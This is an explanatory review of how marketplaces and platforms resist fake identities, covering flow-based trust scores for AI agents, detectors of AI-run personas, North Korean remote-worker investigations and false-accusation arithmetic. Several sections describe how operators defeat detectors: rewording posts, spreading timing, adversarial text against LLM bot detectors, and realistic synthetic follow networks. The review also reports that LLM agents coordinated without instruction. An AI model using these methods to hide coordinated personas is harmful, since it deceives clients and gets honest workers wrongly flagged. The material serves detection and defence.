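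### What it costs to buy $5 of trust

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to help AI agents choose whom to buy from. The paper comes from Circle, which issues USDC, the digital dollar that most of these agents pay with. In its system, trust flows from a buyer to a provider it already pays, then to another customer of that provider, and then to a new provider that this customer also pays. The amount paid at each step sets its capacity.

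Suppose a buyer has paid two providers $6 and $4. At most $10 of trust can leave the buyer, so no newcomer can score more than 10. An attacker who wants a score of 5 for a new provider has to supply a fake customer, because no honest customer has used it. The fake customer pays $3 to the first known provider and $2 to the second, then pays $5 to the attacker's provider. The attacker gets the last payment back, minus a small fee, but the first $5 has gone to providers the attacker doesn't control.

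Splitting the money among more identities doesn't help the attacker. A hundred fake customers who each pay the known providers five cents carry five cents of trust each, which still adds up to $5, and the attacker pays more fees. Paying the first provider $20 doesn't help much either, because the buyer's own link to it carries only $6.

The general result relies on the theorem that a flow can't exceed the total capacity of any set of edges whose removal would cut the destination off from the source. The edges from the known providers to the attacker's fake customers form such a set. An attacker who pays *m* dollars to the known providers therefore gets a score of at most *m*, however many identities share the payment. The buyer's own payments form another such set, which gives the limit of $10.

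Both limits depend on Ramji and colleagues' assumption that the attacker controls none of the buyer's existing providers. If the attacker owned the provider that received $6, a fake customer could pay that provider another $6, the attacker would get the money back, and the attacker's new provider would have a score of 6 for the price of the fees. The proof also requires that no honest customer has ever paid the new provider, so a seller who does some honest business first can earn a higher score without paying for it.

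### How Anduin performed on real payments

Ramji and colleagues studied 66 million payments, worth $6.1 million in total, that agents made between March and August 2026 through x402, a system that builds payments into ordinary web requests. The median payment was one cent. They tried to predict which new provider each buyer would choose next, using the previous 90 days of payments. Only 813 of 136,646 buyers were suitable for the test, because most didn't pay anyone in the following month, and most of the others didn't try a new provider that at least two buyers had already used.

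Plain maximum flow made poor predictions. Many newcomers reached the limit set by the buyer's own spending, so their scores tied for 78% of buyers. Ramji and colleagues therefore designed an *amplified* version, which counts the buyer's payment to a known provider once for each of that provider's other customers who has also paid the newcomer. Suppose a buyer has paid a provider $4. A second customer has paid $8 each to that provider and to a newcomer, and a third has paid $1 to each. Plain flow gives the newcomer a score of 4, and the amplified version gives it 8. The attacker's score still can't exceed what the attacker pays to known providers.

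The table compares these rules with simpler ones. Collaborative filtering, the method behind "customers who bought this also bought that", here counts how many fellow customers have paid the newcomer. The attack costs are the least an attacker would have to spend to rank one provider first, or in the top five, for all 813 buyers. The brackets show each cost as a percentage of the $41,331 that the buyers spent in total.

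| Rule | Correct first choice | Cost of first place | Cost of top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 (526%) | $7,350 (18%) |
| Fellow customers' total spending | 12.1% | $0.02 (0%) | $0.02 (0%) |
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 (0.9%) | $138 (0.3%) |
| Plain maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 (11%) | $2,420 (6%) |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 (20%) | $1,661 (4%) |

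The amplified rule predicts almost as well as collaborative filtering and costs 23 times as much to manipulate. This is good evidence that a rating can resist fake identities and still be useful, which wasn't obvious from the theory.

Ramji and colleagues also report a slightly better prediction rate, 23.6%, for a version that takes the logarithm of each total so that one big payment doesn't dominate. But the 20% attack cost does not apply to that version. Logarithms also bring back some of the advantage of splitting, because $5 from one identity counts as ln(1 + 5), or 1.8, while $5 split across a hundred identities counts as 100 × ln(1 + 0.05), or 4.9.

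The costs look smaller in dollars. Taking first place for all 813 buyers would cost about $10 per buyer. An attacker would probably target the biggest buyers, and the largest, which had spent $12,612, would cost only $291 to fool, or 2.3% of its spending. Attackers also don't always need first place. If buyers look at five candidates before choosing, the relevant cost across the whole group is 4% of spending rather than 20%.

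### Refusing payments that trust can't cover

An agent can ignore a rating and pay a stranger far more than the evidence supports. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) applies Bazaar's rule to the payment itself. Its program runs on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, and blocks any payment that the available trust can't cover. Like Bazaar, it sets trust aside while a payment is pending, so an attacker can't use the same trust for several payments at once. This protection seems necessary, since a few cents is enough to manipulate the typical rating in today's agent registries.

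The resulting guarantee covers all of an attacker's identities together. At any moment, honest agents can have no more money at risk than the total trust they have extended to those identities. If honest agents have extended two links of $10 each to the attacker, at most $20 is at risk, even if the attacker's identities give each other links worth $1,000.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with between 1 and 10,000 Sybil identities. Under two ordinary rules, based on the number or value of positive reviews, the money at risk grew in proportion to the number of identities. With AgentValve, it stayed the same. The theorem already implied this result, because the researchers had fixed the amount of trust that crossed into the attacker's region. The test shows that the software works as designed, but it doesn't show how much trust a real attacker could win.

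AgentValve's initial trust comes from a group of participants called TrustRoots, who must all be honest. A new provider can pay a non-refundable fee to get an equal amount of trust from one of them, so $100 of starting trust costs $100 however many accounts share it. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) describes a trade-off between resisting Sybil identities, working for many purposes and doing without any trusted party. AgentValve accepts some reliance on trusted parties, as a freelance site already does.

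Attackers can also pose as buyers, pay honest agents and then complain, which destroys trust along the whole path connecting them to those agents. AgentValve limits this damage by capping path length. If a path can have at most *H* steps, each dollar an attacker pays to honest agents can destroy at most *H* − 1 dollars of trust among those agents. In an artificial worst case with 16 steps, each dollar destroyed 15 dollars of trust. On a network built from real payments, the average peaked at 3.6 dollars.

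AgentValve's guarantee also covers only the money at risk at any one moment, and losses can add up over time. If a buyer doesn't notice a problem before the feedback deadline, AgentValve treats the silence as neutral and restores the trust, so the attacker can cheat again. This would be a serious weakness for programming work, where a client may discover bad code months after paying for it.

### How well this would work for labor

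Hiring produces much less data than buying small services, and real trust networks can be thin even among agents. Zhang and colleagues built a network of 1,055 agents and 1,628 links from six months of Ethereum payments. For 44% of sampled payments, the network had too little trust to cover the amount by any route, although none exceeded about $12. Artificial networks with six links per agent carried nearly all payments, so the problem may shrink as the market grows.

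A freelance site would probably have more links than that, but it would also need more trust per job, since the average sale in the eBay data was about £14. A client who has hired two freelancers for $600 and $400 has at most $1,000 of trust to send out, so Bazaar would flag every unfamiliar worker for a $2,000 job. A client who has never hired anyone has no trust to send. Post and colleagues suggest that instead of blocking flagged sales, a marketplace could require escrow, where a third party holds the money until the buyer is satisfied. This seems sensible for freelance work, though it does little for a client whose main risk is giving a stranger access to its systems.

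Thin histories hurt new workers most, because they start with no flow from any client. Bazaar gives them two ways to get started. An existing user can vouch for them and lose trust if the new worker cheats, which favours people who already know someone on the site. New workers can also leave a refundable deposit, and the marketplace gives them links of the same value in return.

Deposits have the same problem as entry fees. At the Indonesian wage in the Idena study, a worker would need about 174 eight-hour days to earn a $1,000 deposit. The cell in Beijing could fund that deposit for each of twenty personas from about sixteen days of income, and would get the money back as long as the clients were satisfied. A site could ask for less by withholding part of a worker's first few payments, as Idena did with rewards, but the wait would still be hardest on the poorest workers.

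An operator may also be able to avoid the newcomer's dues by renting an account that already has years of good reviews. The attack costs in *Anduin* may also overstate what an operator would lose in a labor market, because Ramji and colleagues count every dollar that an attacker pays to honest providers as lost. On a freelance site, that money buys work. The cell that Nisos watched sometimes passed its coding to outside contractors, so it would have paid for some work anyway. If an operator like this pays honest freelancers through client accounts it controls, the trust it gains may cost almost nothing extra.

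It is also harder to assume that a buyer's existing providers are honest when they sell labor. If the client with the web shop hired one of the operator's five personas on a site that used Anduin's rule, the operator could use that payment to raise the scores of the other four at the cost of fees. Anduin uses payments and ignores feedback, so this would work even if the client was unhappy with the job. Bazaar does better here because it creates a link only after positive feedback.

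Some kinds of manipulation would become much less useful. "Feedback building" only links two of the freelancer's own identities, which adds nothing to the trust they receive from honest clients. Opening a new account would no longer be a good way to escape bad reviews, because the account would start with no trust.

An operator would find it harder to fill a client's shortlist but could still do it, since each persona could show the full score of a shared link. A site could calculate the flow to all the bidders on a job together, so that five personas behind the same $500 link would have to share the $500, but honest workers who got their start from the same client would have to share it too.

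Flow-based rules are least effective against operators whose work is good enough to satisfy clients. If the Beijing cell had earned its $1.64 million on one site that used Bazaar, and the clients had left positive feedback, the site would have recorded $1.64 million of trust. That would be a fair record of the work, but the clients would still not know whom they had hired.

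## Whether AI-generated personas remove the traces that link accounts

Clients who want to know whom they have hired still need someone to link accounts. Linkage depends on an operator with many personas eventually letting two of them share a trace. Sceptics and defenders of linkage mostly focus on different traces. Sceptics argue that AI can now give every persona its own prose, face and schedule at almost no cost, so personas will soon have no traces in common. Defenders reply that better prose doesn't give an operator a second bank account or more hours in the day.

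### Judging one profile at a time

Before generative AI, people who looked carefully could usually recognise a fake profile. In *Social Turing Tests*, Wang, Mohanlal and colleagues (2012) showed 1,341 people real and fake profiles from Facebook and Renren and asked which were fake. Most participants were crowdworkers who earned about a cent per profile, and the rest were undergraduates and experts (computer science professors and graduate students). Roughly half the profiles each person saw were fake.

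Many individuals did poorly, so the researchers also took a majority vote within each group. The experts' vote missed 3% to 16% of the fakes, depending on the country, and never flagged a real person. The crowdworkers' vote missed 19% to 63% and flagged at most 2% of real people.

The fake Facebook profiles were fairly easy targets. The researchers found them by searching for profiles whose photographs also appeared elsewhere on the web, and kept those that disappeared from Facebook within six weeks. The same search would miss a newly generated face, which appears nowhere else. Messages from strangers have probably lasted better as a clue. Several Chinese experts noticed people asking on a profile whether they knew its owner, or why they had received a friend request. An operator can't remove those messages by improving the profile, because other people write them.

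When people have only the text to go on, they now identify AI writing about as accurately as they would by guessing. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found 50 to 52% accuracy.

Detectors trained on older fake accounts also do worse on AI-run accounts. *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (Bu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a text-based detector classified 69.7% of accounts correctly in a large Twitter collection, but 50.8% in a collection of AI-run accounts. If a detector uses a language model to classify accounts, an attacker can also write text designed to mislead the model. *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems* (Orenstein, 2026) found that such attacks cut accuracy by up to 48%, while a combination of several models stayed at 86%.

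The evidence on faces and live video is thinner and comes mostly from individual cases. Microsoft's *Jasper Sleet* describes North Korean workers who used AI to put new photographs into stolen documents and make their own portraits look more professional. *i³ Threat Advisory*, from DTEX, which sells software against insider threats, reports that some operators used streaming tools to connect several workers to one company's video call. *Insights into Suspected DPRK Workers*, the security firm Huntress' account of its 2026 investigations, mentions a new employee who was reluctant to appear on camera and refused to show the room. The employer cited this behaviour only after another security company had warned it about the employee and Huntress had investigated. These cases don't show how often interviewers or software notice such tactics.

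### Text that never repeats

A site can also compare texts from different accounts without determining whether AI wrote them. The best test of this approach comes from Telegram, a messaging service where channels broadcast to subscribers. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) added invented campaigns to real messages from 195 public channels covering the conflicts in Gaza and Iran. They therefore knew exactly which channels belonged to each campaign, as investigators of real operations almost never do.

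A typical campaign had ten channels. Each one imitated a real channel's writing style, published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, and added four posts that promoted the campaign's story. A language model wrote both kinds of post. The researchers generated every campaign three times and scored each detector by the chance that it would rank a random campaign channel above a random real one, so 1 is a perfect score and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

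| What the detector compares | Score on an easy campaign | Score after a simple change |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 when channels copy each other | 0.36–0.53 when each channel rewords the story |
| Links posted within an hour | 1.00 when channels share a link | About 0.5 without one |
| Posts in the same two minutes | 0.95–0.97 when all post within five minutes | 0.42–0.54 when posts are spread over six hours |
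| Similar words | 0.86–0.93 when the story has distinctive names | 0.74–0.80 when it has none |
| Similar meaning | 1.00 at four story posts a day | 0.87–0.94 at one a day |

An operator with a language model can defeat the first three detectors at no extra cost. The detector that compares meaning is much harder to escape. It converts each post into a list of numbers that represents the post's meaning, then counts how often two channels publish posts with nearly the same numbers. It worked even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

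The detector's scores for the quieter campaigns overstate how well it finds them. On average, the ten channels it ranked most suspicious included one member of the reworded campaign, and only 0.3 members when each channel also wrote in its own borrowed voice. To catch eight of the ten channels in the borrowed-voice campaign, it had to flag 16.6% of the genuine channels, or about 32, so four out of five flagged channels would be falsely accused.

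The results probably overstate slightly how well the detectors work, because the campaigns used Qwen2.5-72B, an open model much weaker than the best ones available by December 2026. But an operator who writes by hand may vary the wording less than any model does.

Comparing meaning would help much less in a labor market. The detector works on political campaigns because they have to repeat their message, but an operator who wants five salaries can have each persona answer a different advert. Even if the operator sends five of the fifty proposals for the same web shop, all fifty will be about web shops, so the shared topic won't set the operator's five apart.

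### Whose writing style a detector measures

Stylometry measures writing habits instead of content, so it seems to avoid this problem only if the operator's own habits remain in the text. If an operator has a model rewrite everything, misspellings disappear and most of the remaining habits come from the model. Dolos matched 95% of texts to the right freelancer, but its test predates modern language models.

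Those habits can still be quite recognisable. In the same study, Antonakaki and Ioannidis had a model imitate 100 real Telegram channels and trained a simple classifier on short sequences of letters. It separated the imitations from the channels' real posts with a score of 0.96, while the baseline, real posts from an earlier period, scored 0.66. The model left a clear fingerprint, but everyone else who uses that model leaves it too, so on a freelance site the fingerprint would group an operator's personas with thousands of honest workers.

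Moltbook offers a natural test, since nearly all of its text comes from language models. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, examined 447,043 comments from the network's first two weeks and found that four accounts had written 32% of the comments in the main analysis. If one operator's text had a common style, these accounts should have resembled each other. Average similarity (higher means closer texts) was 0.157 between comments by the same one of the four accounts and 0.160 between comments by two different ones, compared with 0.258 for ordinary accounts. The four accounts therefore wrote more varied text than ordinary accounts did, and a search for similar writing would have missed them. Li's measure captures topic as well as style, so this isn't a pure test of stylometry.

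The comparison is harder still when honest users also rely on AI. Antonakaki and Ioannidis repeated their test in a simulated Telegram where the same model also wrote the ordinary channels' posts. The score of the detector that compares meaning fell from perfect to about 0.6, and the typical ordinary channel's measured similarity to the others was about 40 times as high as in the real data. Part of the drop occurred because the campaign channels also published more cover posts in the simulation. But honest workers on freelance sites increasingly rely on AI too, and when thousands of them use the same one-click proposal tool, similar proposals are no reason for suspicion.

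An operator's habits may survive in the material they give the model. Group-IB, another security firm, found an archive of replies to job adverts that a suspected North Korean group had sorted by skill and platform. The group used several workers' names in these replies and had saved some of its ChatGPT prompts. The oldest files dated from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so AI improved an existing system of templates. Proposals that make the same unusual offer in the same order might still link two personas after a model has reworded every sentence, though Group-IB found the archive through shared accounts, not its text.

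### Timing

The timing of their comments linked the four Moltbook accounts. At least two of the four commented on each of 877 posts, and the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li also found that 99.8% of their comments with a usable timestamp came on a single day, 5 February 2026.

Busy bots might sometimes comment on the same post at nearly the same time by chance. The accounts took about 12 minutes on average to comment on a new post. If two unrelated bots each waited a random time with that average, the median gap between their comments would be about eight minutes (12 × ln 2, assuming exponential waiting times). The observed gap of 12 seconds is far shorter, so someone almost certainly coordinated the accounts. Li attributes all four to one human controller in one passage but elsewhere accepts that the varied text might point to several operators. A shared script would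 explain the timing whether one person or several ran the accounts.

This timing trace was easy to lose, however. The four accounts' share of comments fell to 0.5% after Moltbook intervened, and the 12-second gap disappeared. In the Telegram test, spreading posts over six hours made the timing detector no better than guessing.

AI agents add a new kind of trace, because many of them follow a schedule. The software behind most Moltbook agents wakes them every four hours or more to read and post. Li measured regularity by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. An agent that posts every four hours, give or take one hour, scores 0.25. Li treated scores below 0.5 as a sign that the agent ran by itself, and scores above 1 as a sign that a person was prompting it. Of 9,838 agents with enough posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5 and 54.8% scored above 1.

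Li's main check on this method is unreliable because the paper contradicts itself about the result. Moltbook shut down for 44 hours and made all agents log in again. Li claims in one place that human-prompted agents returned first and in another that automated agents did. A regular schedule is also weak evidence of who owns an agent, since thousands of unrelated people leave the default setting unchanged.

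*MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) defines a burst of joint activity on Moltbook as at least five agents acting on the same post within ten minutes. Its 30 days of data contain 5,479 bursts, which averaged nearly nine agents and lasted four minutes on average. Posts with a burst received about six times as much early engagement as similar posts without one, or nearly five times as much excluding accounts connected to Moltbook's maintenance.

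These figures show that bursts are common and go together with attention, but not how many bursts came from a single operator, because a popular post attracts unrelated agents too. The researchers had only Moltbook's spam labels, not confirmed cases, and did not measure any detector's accuracy. MoltGraph is therefore a dataset on which others could test detectors.

Working hours are the nearest equivalent in remote jobs. In February 2026 an Australian healthcare organisation asked Huntress to look at three employees who claimed to be Chinese. Six months of logs showed that each did less than half of their work during the expected hours, and that activity peaked at exactly midnight UTC. That is 9 a.m. in North Korea, but Huntress points out that it also falls within the working day in China and Australia. The peak can therefore support an existing suspicion, but it is weak evidence on its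 own.

An operator can have an AI agent send messages and code at whatever hours suit each persona, but live meetings are harder to move. If an operator has four jobs, each with a daily one-hour meeting at a random hour of the same eight-hour day, the chance that no two meetings clash is (8 × 7 × 6 × 5)/8⁴, or 41%. The operator would therefore have a clash on 59% of days. Each employer would see only an occasional absence, and a facilitator could attend some of the meetings, but the absences and the reliance on facilitators would still limit how many jobs one person could hold.

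### Network ties

In early studies of AI-run accounts, connections between accounts were more revealing than their text. Yang and Menczer (2024), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, found 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT. Programs that look for AI text could not tell them from human accounts. Botometer, a well-known tool that uses over 1,000 features of an account, also rated them as human-like, although Yang and Menczer note that this version was trained before ChatGPT came out. But the accounts linked to the same websites, used similar hashtags and replied to each other, which made the group easy to see.

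In *BotSim*, Qiao, Li and colleagues (2025) simulated a social network in which AI-run accounts post and comment by themselves, and used it to build a dataset called BotSim-24. Detection methods that had worked on older datasets did worse on this one.

The later cross-test by Bu and colleagues suggests that the loss depends on which data a detector uses. They trained detectors on the Twitter collection and tested them on BotSim-24, where the text detector's score fell to 50.8%. Five detectors that use the network of connections scored between 72.7% and 89.9%, and four of them scored higher on BotSim-24 than on the Twitter collection. This fits what Yang and Menczer saw, because the simulated accounts still connected to each other like bots even though they wrote like people. The comparison is rough, since the two collections contain different mixes of accounts.

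Bu and colleagues then showed that an operator could make fake accounts' connections realistic too. They trained small language models to imitate how real Twitter users choose whom to follow and how often they interact with each contact. They mixed 1,000 of these accounts with 1,000 real ones, so guessing would be right half the time. Three of the network detectors scored between 69% and 74%. When the researchers removed both kinds of training, the same detectors scored between 85% and 88%. The models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so an operator wouldn't need expensive hardware to create realistic connections.

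However, the fake accounts in this experiment mostly connected with each other, and following someone is free. In a labor market, the valuable connections are contracts that honest clients have paid for, which AI can help a persona win but can't generate.

AI agents may also coordinate when nobody tells them to. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) simulated a social network with 50 agents. Ten were told to promote a political candidate and a hashtag, and 40 played ordinary users. The researchers ran three versions of the simulation. In one, the ten agents knew only their goal. In another, they also knew who their teammates were. In the most organised version, they met every five rounds to agree on a strategy.

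To measure coordination, the researchers compared which posts each pair of agents had shared. The average similarity was 0.11 among ordinary users. Among the ten campaign agents, it was 0.28 when they knew only the goal, 0.31 when they knew their teammates, and 0.35 when they planned together. Text similarity was also higher among the campaign agents, at 0.89 to 0.91 compared with about 0.62 for ordinary users. Language models simulated both groups, so a shared model can't explain the difference.

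The researchers did not test a detector on this network, and nobody had told the ten agents to hide. An operator who told them to hide would presumably leave fewer traces. Investigators still face a problem, because agents that had not been told about each other shared the same posts more than twice as often as ordinary users did. Agents with different owners but the same goal could therefore look like one operator's team.

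### Images and documents

Two of the three healthcare employees had each sent their employer photographs of a passport, an identity card and an electricity bill. Each set looked plausible by itself. Huntress compared the sets and found that someone had photographed the passports eight minutes apart, from the same angle and with the same model of phone. Both passports came from Shenzhen and had issue dates one day apart. The identity cards named the same police station and had the same validity dates, and both people supposedly lived on the same street. Their pictures of the back of the identity card apparently showed the same physical card, with the same visible damage.

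The electricity bills seem to have come from a low-quality template. Both contained the same nonsense words, such as "dlutter" for "clutter", and links to a power company in Arizona.

These matches arose because one person prepared both sets of documents in one sitting and reused whatever was at hand. AI could have produced the sets without any of the matches, since it can easily change a face, a background or an address. But the person would still have to remember to vary the date, the street, the phone and the time of day for each new persona. AI tools can even add matches, as when the North Korean group that Microsoft described gave several personas versions of one generated portrait.

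These two workers also made the mistake of joining the same employer, which therefore held both sets.

### Devices, connections and money

AI can't directly change the equipment an operator uses. In August 2026, Huntress examined the laptop of a new employee at a financial company. Hours after the laptop reached a private home, someone connected a small device that allows another person to control a computer over the internet. A few days later, someone connected a video adapter that the computer treats as a webcam. The employee's profile picture was an altered photograph of someone else. A careful operator could have generated a new face in seconds, but would still have needed a way to use a laptop in another country.

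Internet connections are weaker evidence. All three healthcare employees hid their location with the same commercial service, which other North Korean workers have also used. Huntress warns that many people use such services for legitimate reasons, and treats their use only as supporting evidence.

Payments to different personas often lead back to one place, and the device used to move the money may too. DTEX has seen workers use a company laptop to open several new accounts under names unrelated to the one their employer knew. For one persona, Group-IB found login details for three payment services and a bank account, along with three accounts for remote-control software. Any of these could link the persona to another that shares it.

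A database that Moltbook had left unsecured linked 1.5 million agents to 17,000 people, or about 88 agents per person. No analysis of the agents' writing or timing has produced anything close to such a complete list of owners. The number of agents is a poor measure of activity, however, because anyone could register more with a simple loop, and Li counted only 55,932 agents that posted or commented in two weeks.

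An investigator with only the public accounts, however, would have found almost nobody running agents in bulk. Moltbook asks owners to claim their agents through an account on X, and Mukherjee and colleagues found 9,019 such accounts for 11,874 agents. One belonged to Moltbook's creator and had 2,328 agents, which the researchers attribute to maintenance and testing. No other account had more than four. The researchers' data include only agents that were visible on the site, and many registered agents may never have done anything, so this count doesn't contradict the earlier one.

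### The work itself

Group-IB began with one email address from GitLab's investigation and traced it to a GitHub account. In October 2023 the account's owner claimed to be a developer in Argentina. In May 2024 the same account advertised a developer in Texas with nearly the same technical skills. Other accounts had contributed to its projects, and their commit records contained more email addresses. Another persona presented almost identical projects under two more names. Group-IB concluded that the group behind the accounts kept one pool of projects, résumés and web pages and reused it with new biographies.

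AI could change this habit. Writing a convincing set of sample projects used to take weeks, so reusing old ones made sense. An AI agent can now produce a new set in a day or less. Yet the group was still reusing its pool in March 2026, when models could already write such projects fairly well. Old projects have a history that new ones lack. An operator can fake the dates, as with the persona whose GitHub page claimed contributions from before the account existed, but the site that hosts the code records when the files arrived.

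If many operators and honest workers ask the same model for a sample web shop, their projects will also resemble each other. Similar code would then be weak evidence that accounts share an operator, as similar proposals already are. Email addresses and account names in the project's records should stay more useful, because they show who uploaded the code.

### Operators who made no mistakes

All these hiring cases have a serious selection bias, because investigators write about the operators they caught, and they caught them because of mistakes. Huntress's client already suspected the three healthcare employees, and Group-IB started from an address that GitLab had already exposed. If another operator had photographed the passports on different days with different phones, no report would describe it. The cases therefore show that some operators share a lot between personas, but not how many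 do.

Some of the other evidence avoids this bias. In the Telegram experiment, the researchers planted the campaigns themselves, so they could count the ones each detector missed. The leaked Moltbook database listed both careful and careless owners. After its first case at a financial company, Huntress searched its other clients' computers for the same two devices and found one more suspected worker, who had started 13 days earlier. Searching this way is better than waiting for an employer to complain, but it finds only operators who use the same equipment.

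A large site could estimate how many operators it misses by comparing two independent searches. Suppose a check of devices exposes 100 operators, a search for reused portfolios exposes 80, and 40 appear in both. The device check found half of the operators that the portfolio search found, so it may have found half of all operators, which would make about 200 in total. The true number is probably higher, because an operator who is careful about devices is likely to be careful about portfolios too.

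### Better personas and more personas

The table sorts the traces by what AI can change. Most entries in the second column concern how convincing a single persona looks, while those in the third exist because one operator is running several personas.

| Trace | What AI varies cheaply | What personas may still share | What AI may add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Wording, tone, language | Templates and prompts | One model's habits |
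| Faces and voices | Portraits, accents | The person on live calls | Versions of one portrait |
| Documents | Photographs, layout | A supplier, a template, one working session | Repeated errors |
| Timing | When messages and code go out | Hours free for meetings | Default schedules, scripted gaps |
| Network ties | Links among the operator's accounts | Clients and referees | Agents that favour the same content |
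| Devices and connections | Very little | Laptops and remote-control equipment | Logins to AI services |
| Money | Very little | The place where pay ends up | Bills for AI services |
| The work | New samples, rewritten portfolios | Old projects and their upload records | Near-identical AI-written code |

The sceptics are largely right about writing style, faces and the look of a document. AI has made each weak evidence even when a site can compare many accounts, partly because honest workers use the same tools. The defenders are right about money, equipment and live meetings, which are roughly as hard for an operator to manage as before. Reused work and documents fall in between. AI makes reuse easy to avoid, but the operator still has to make the effort every time.

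AI can also help operators avoid slips that link their personas. The largest team that GitLab exposed had already written software that seems partly designed to stop work going out under the wrong name. If tools like this make slips rarer, operators can either run the same number of personas more safely or run more of them. In the earlier example, an operator with 20 personas and a 2% chance of a visible link between any two had a 98% chance of at least one slip. If AI cuts the 2% to 0.2%, the risk across the same 190 pairs falls to 1 − 0.998¹⁹⁰, or 32%. With 63 personas, which make 1,953 pairs, the risk returns to 98%. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of personas, so making slips ten times rarer lets an operator run only about three times as many personas at the same risk.

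An operator with four personas gains much more safety, since the risk drops from 11% to about 1%. The Moscow operator needed only a few personas to get work at six organisations.

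## How often honest workers would be wrongly linked

An operator with four personas makes so few slips that a site can catch the operator only by acting on weaker evidence. That evidence also fits more honest workers, who presumably far outnumber operators on a freelance site. A detector that did well in a study can therefore make mostly false accusations when a site runs it on all its workers.

### From a test set to a million workers

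Suppose a detector finds 90% of Sybil accounts and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. Researchers often test on equal numbers of each, as the Renren team did with 1,000 real accounts and 1,000 Sybil ones. There, the detector would flag 900 Sybil accounts and 10 honest ones, so about 99% of its flags would be right.

Suppose a site has a million worker accounts, and 0.5% of them (5,000) are Sybil identities. The detector finds 4,500 of these, but it also flags 1% of the other 995,000 accounts, which belong to 9,950 honest workers. Only 31% of the 14,450 flagged accounts are Sybil identities.

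Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.05% would leave about 500 false flags and raise precision to 90%. Finding every Sybil identity without lowering the false-positive rate would raise precision only to 33%, so a site worried about false accusations should lower that rate first.

A rate as low as 0.05% is hard to confirm. At that rate, a test on 1,000 honest accounts would produce half an error on average, so finding none would be weak evidence that the rate is that low. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.05%, a team would need to test about 6,000 confirmed honest accounts and find no errors.

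The 0.5% share is also only an assumption. If 5% of accounts were Sybil identities, 83% of the accounts the original detector flagged would be Sybil identities. A site that doesn't know its own share can still estimate the detector's precision by having staff investigate a random sample of flagged accounts.

### Half a trillion pairs

A detector that compares accounts two at a time has many more chances to make a mistake. A million accounts make about 500 billion pairs (1,000,000 × 999,999/2). If the 5,000 Sybil identities belong to operators with five each, only 10,000 of those pairs share an operator, or one in 50 million. In the data for Detego's pair test, about four in five pairs shared an operator.

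With one error per billion honest pairs, the detector would create about 500 false links, which is tolerable next to 9,000 true ones. An error rate of one per million would still look outstanding in most studies, but it would create 500,000 false links, making 98% of all links wrong.

Grouping the accounts can spread these errors. If a program links A to B and B to C, it may put all three in one cluster even though nothing directly connects A and C. In a random network, one large cluster forms quite suddenly as false links increase. At two errors per million pairs, the average worker has two false links, and about 80% of all workers are in that cluster.

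Real errors aren't random, so false links can concentrate in one group of honest workers. Thirty freelancers in one shared office make 435 pairs, so a detector that put too much weight on office connections could make most of its 500 errors in that building. Random errors, at one per billion pairs, would mostly produce isolated false links. Looking for densely linked groups, as Dolos does, breaks up long chains but doesn't help these thirty people, who are all linked to each other.

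A site can skip most comparisons by checking only accounts that share something rare, such as a bank account. If that leaves ten million pairs, one error per million produces only ten false links. But the remaining honest pairs are harder to judge because they also share a rare detail, so the error rate will go up.

### Adding up weak signals

Investigators usually combine several traces, which is easiest to calculate with odds. If 0.5% of accounts are Sybil identities, the odds that a random account is one are 1 to 199. A trace that is ten times as common among Sybil identities as among honest accounts multiplies those odds by ten.

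| Evidence against an account | Odds | Chance that it is a Sybil identity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 199 | 0.5% |
| One signal | 10 to 199 | 5% |
| Two independent signals | 100 to 199 | 33% |
| Three independent signals | 1,000 to 199 | 83% |

This multiplication works only if the signals are independent, meaning that among honest workers, and among Sybil identities, having one signal doesn't make another more likely. Suppose the three signals are a VPN (a service that hides a user's location behind shared servers), a login location that doesn't match the worker's address, and a recent change of bank account. The VPN causes the mismatch, so the first two signals carry the same information. The probability that an accusation is right is then 33% instead of 83%.

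The signals an account lacks are also evidence. Suppose a site checks ten independent signals, each of which appears in half of Sybil identities and 5% of honest accounts. More than 11,000 of the 995,000 honest workers would show at least three by chance. If an account shows exactly three, those three alone would imply an 83% chance that it is a Sybil identity, but counting the seven missing signals lowers that chance to about 5%.

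This arithmetic helps explain the FBI's October 2026 advice to employers, called "identity in depth". The FBI warns that no single indicator reliably identifies North Korean workers, because their behaviour overlaps with that of legitimate remote staff. It recommends layered checks throughout employment and attention to behaviours that are suspicious only in combination. Its examples include remote desktop software, hardware for controlling a laptop from elsewhere, and unusually frequent changes of bank account and address. The software and hardware may be parts of one remote-control setup, in which case they are not independent evidence.

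The FBI also wants technical, personnel and security staff to pool information with managers. That should make the signals more independent, since an honest worker is less likely to have both an unusual reference and an unusual device than two unusual entries in the same log.

The FBI gives no weights or error rates, but it warns that aggressive controls carry "unusually high risks" of false positives that harm legitimate employees and shut out qualified applicants. Filtering by name is particularly unfair because operators use stolen names, so the filter may block the victim of the theft. The FBI presents combined signals as grounds for closer scrutiny, which seems right. Even if each accused worker has an 83% chance of being a Sybil identity, about one in six is honest. If banning an honest worker does nine times as much harm as leaving a Sybil identity active, a site should ban only when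 that chance is above 90%. A video call harms an honest worker much less than a ban, so it makes sense on weaker evidence.

### Who looks linked without being so

The honest workers most at risk are those whose circumstances produce several signals at once. A married couple who both freelance from home may share an internet connection, a laptop, a bank account and working hours. Living together explains all four signals, but a program that treated them as independent, each ten times as common among Sybil identities, would put the chance of fraud at 98%.

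Recent migrants may have even more of these ties. Some share a crowded flat, receive pay through a relative's bank account until they can open their own, and sign up with help from the same friend or charity. They may also work the same hours as clients in their home country, which could make their stated location look false.

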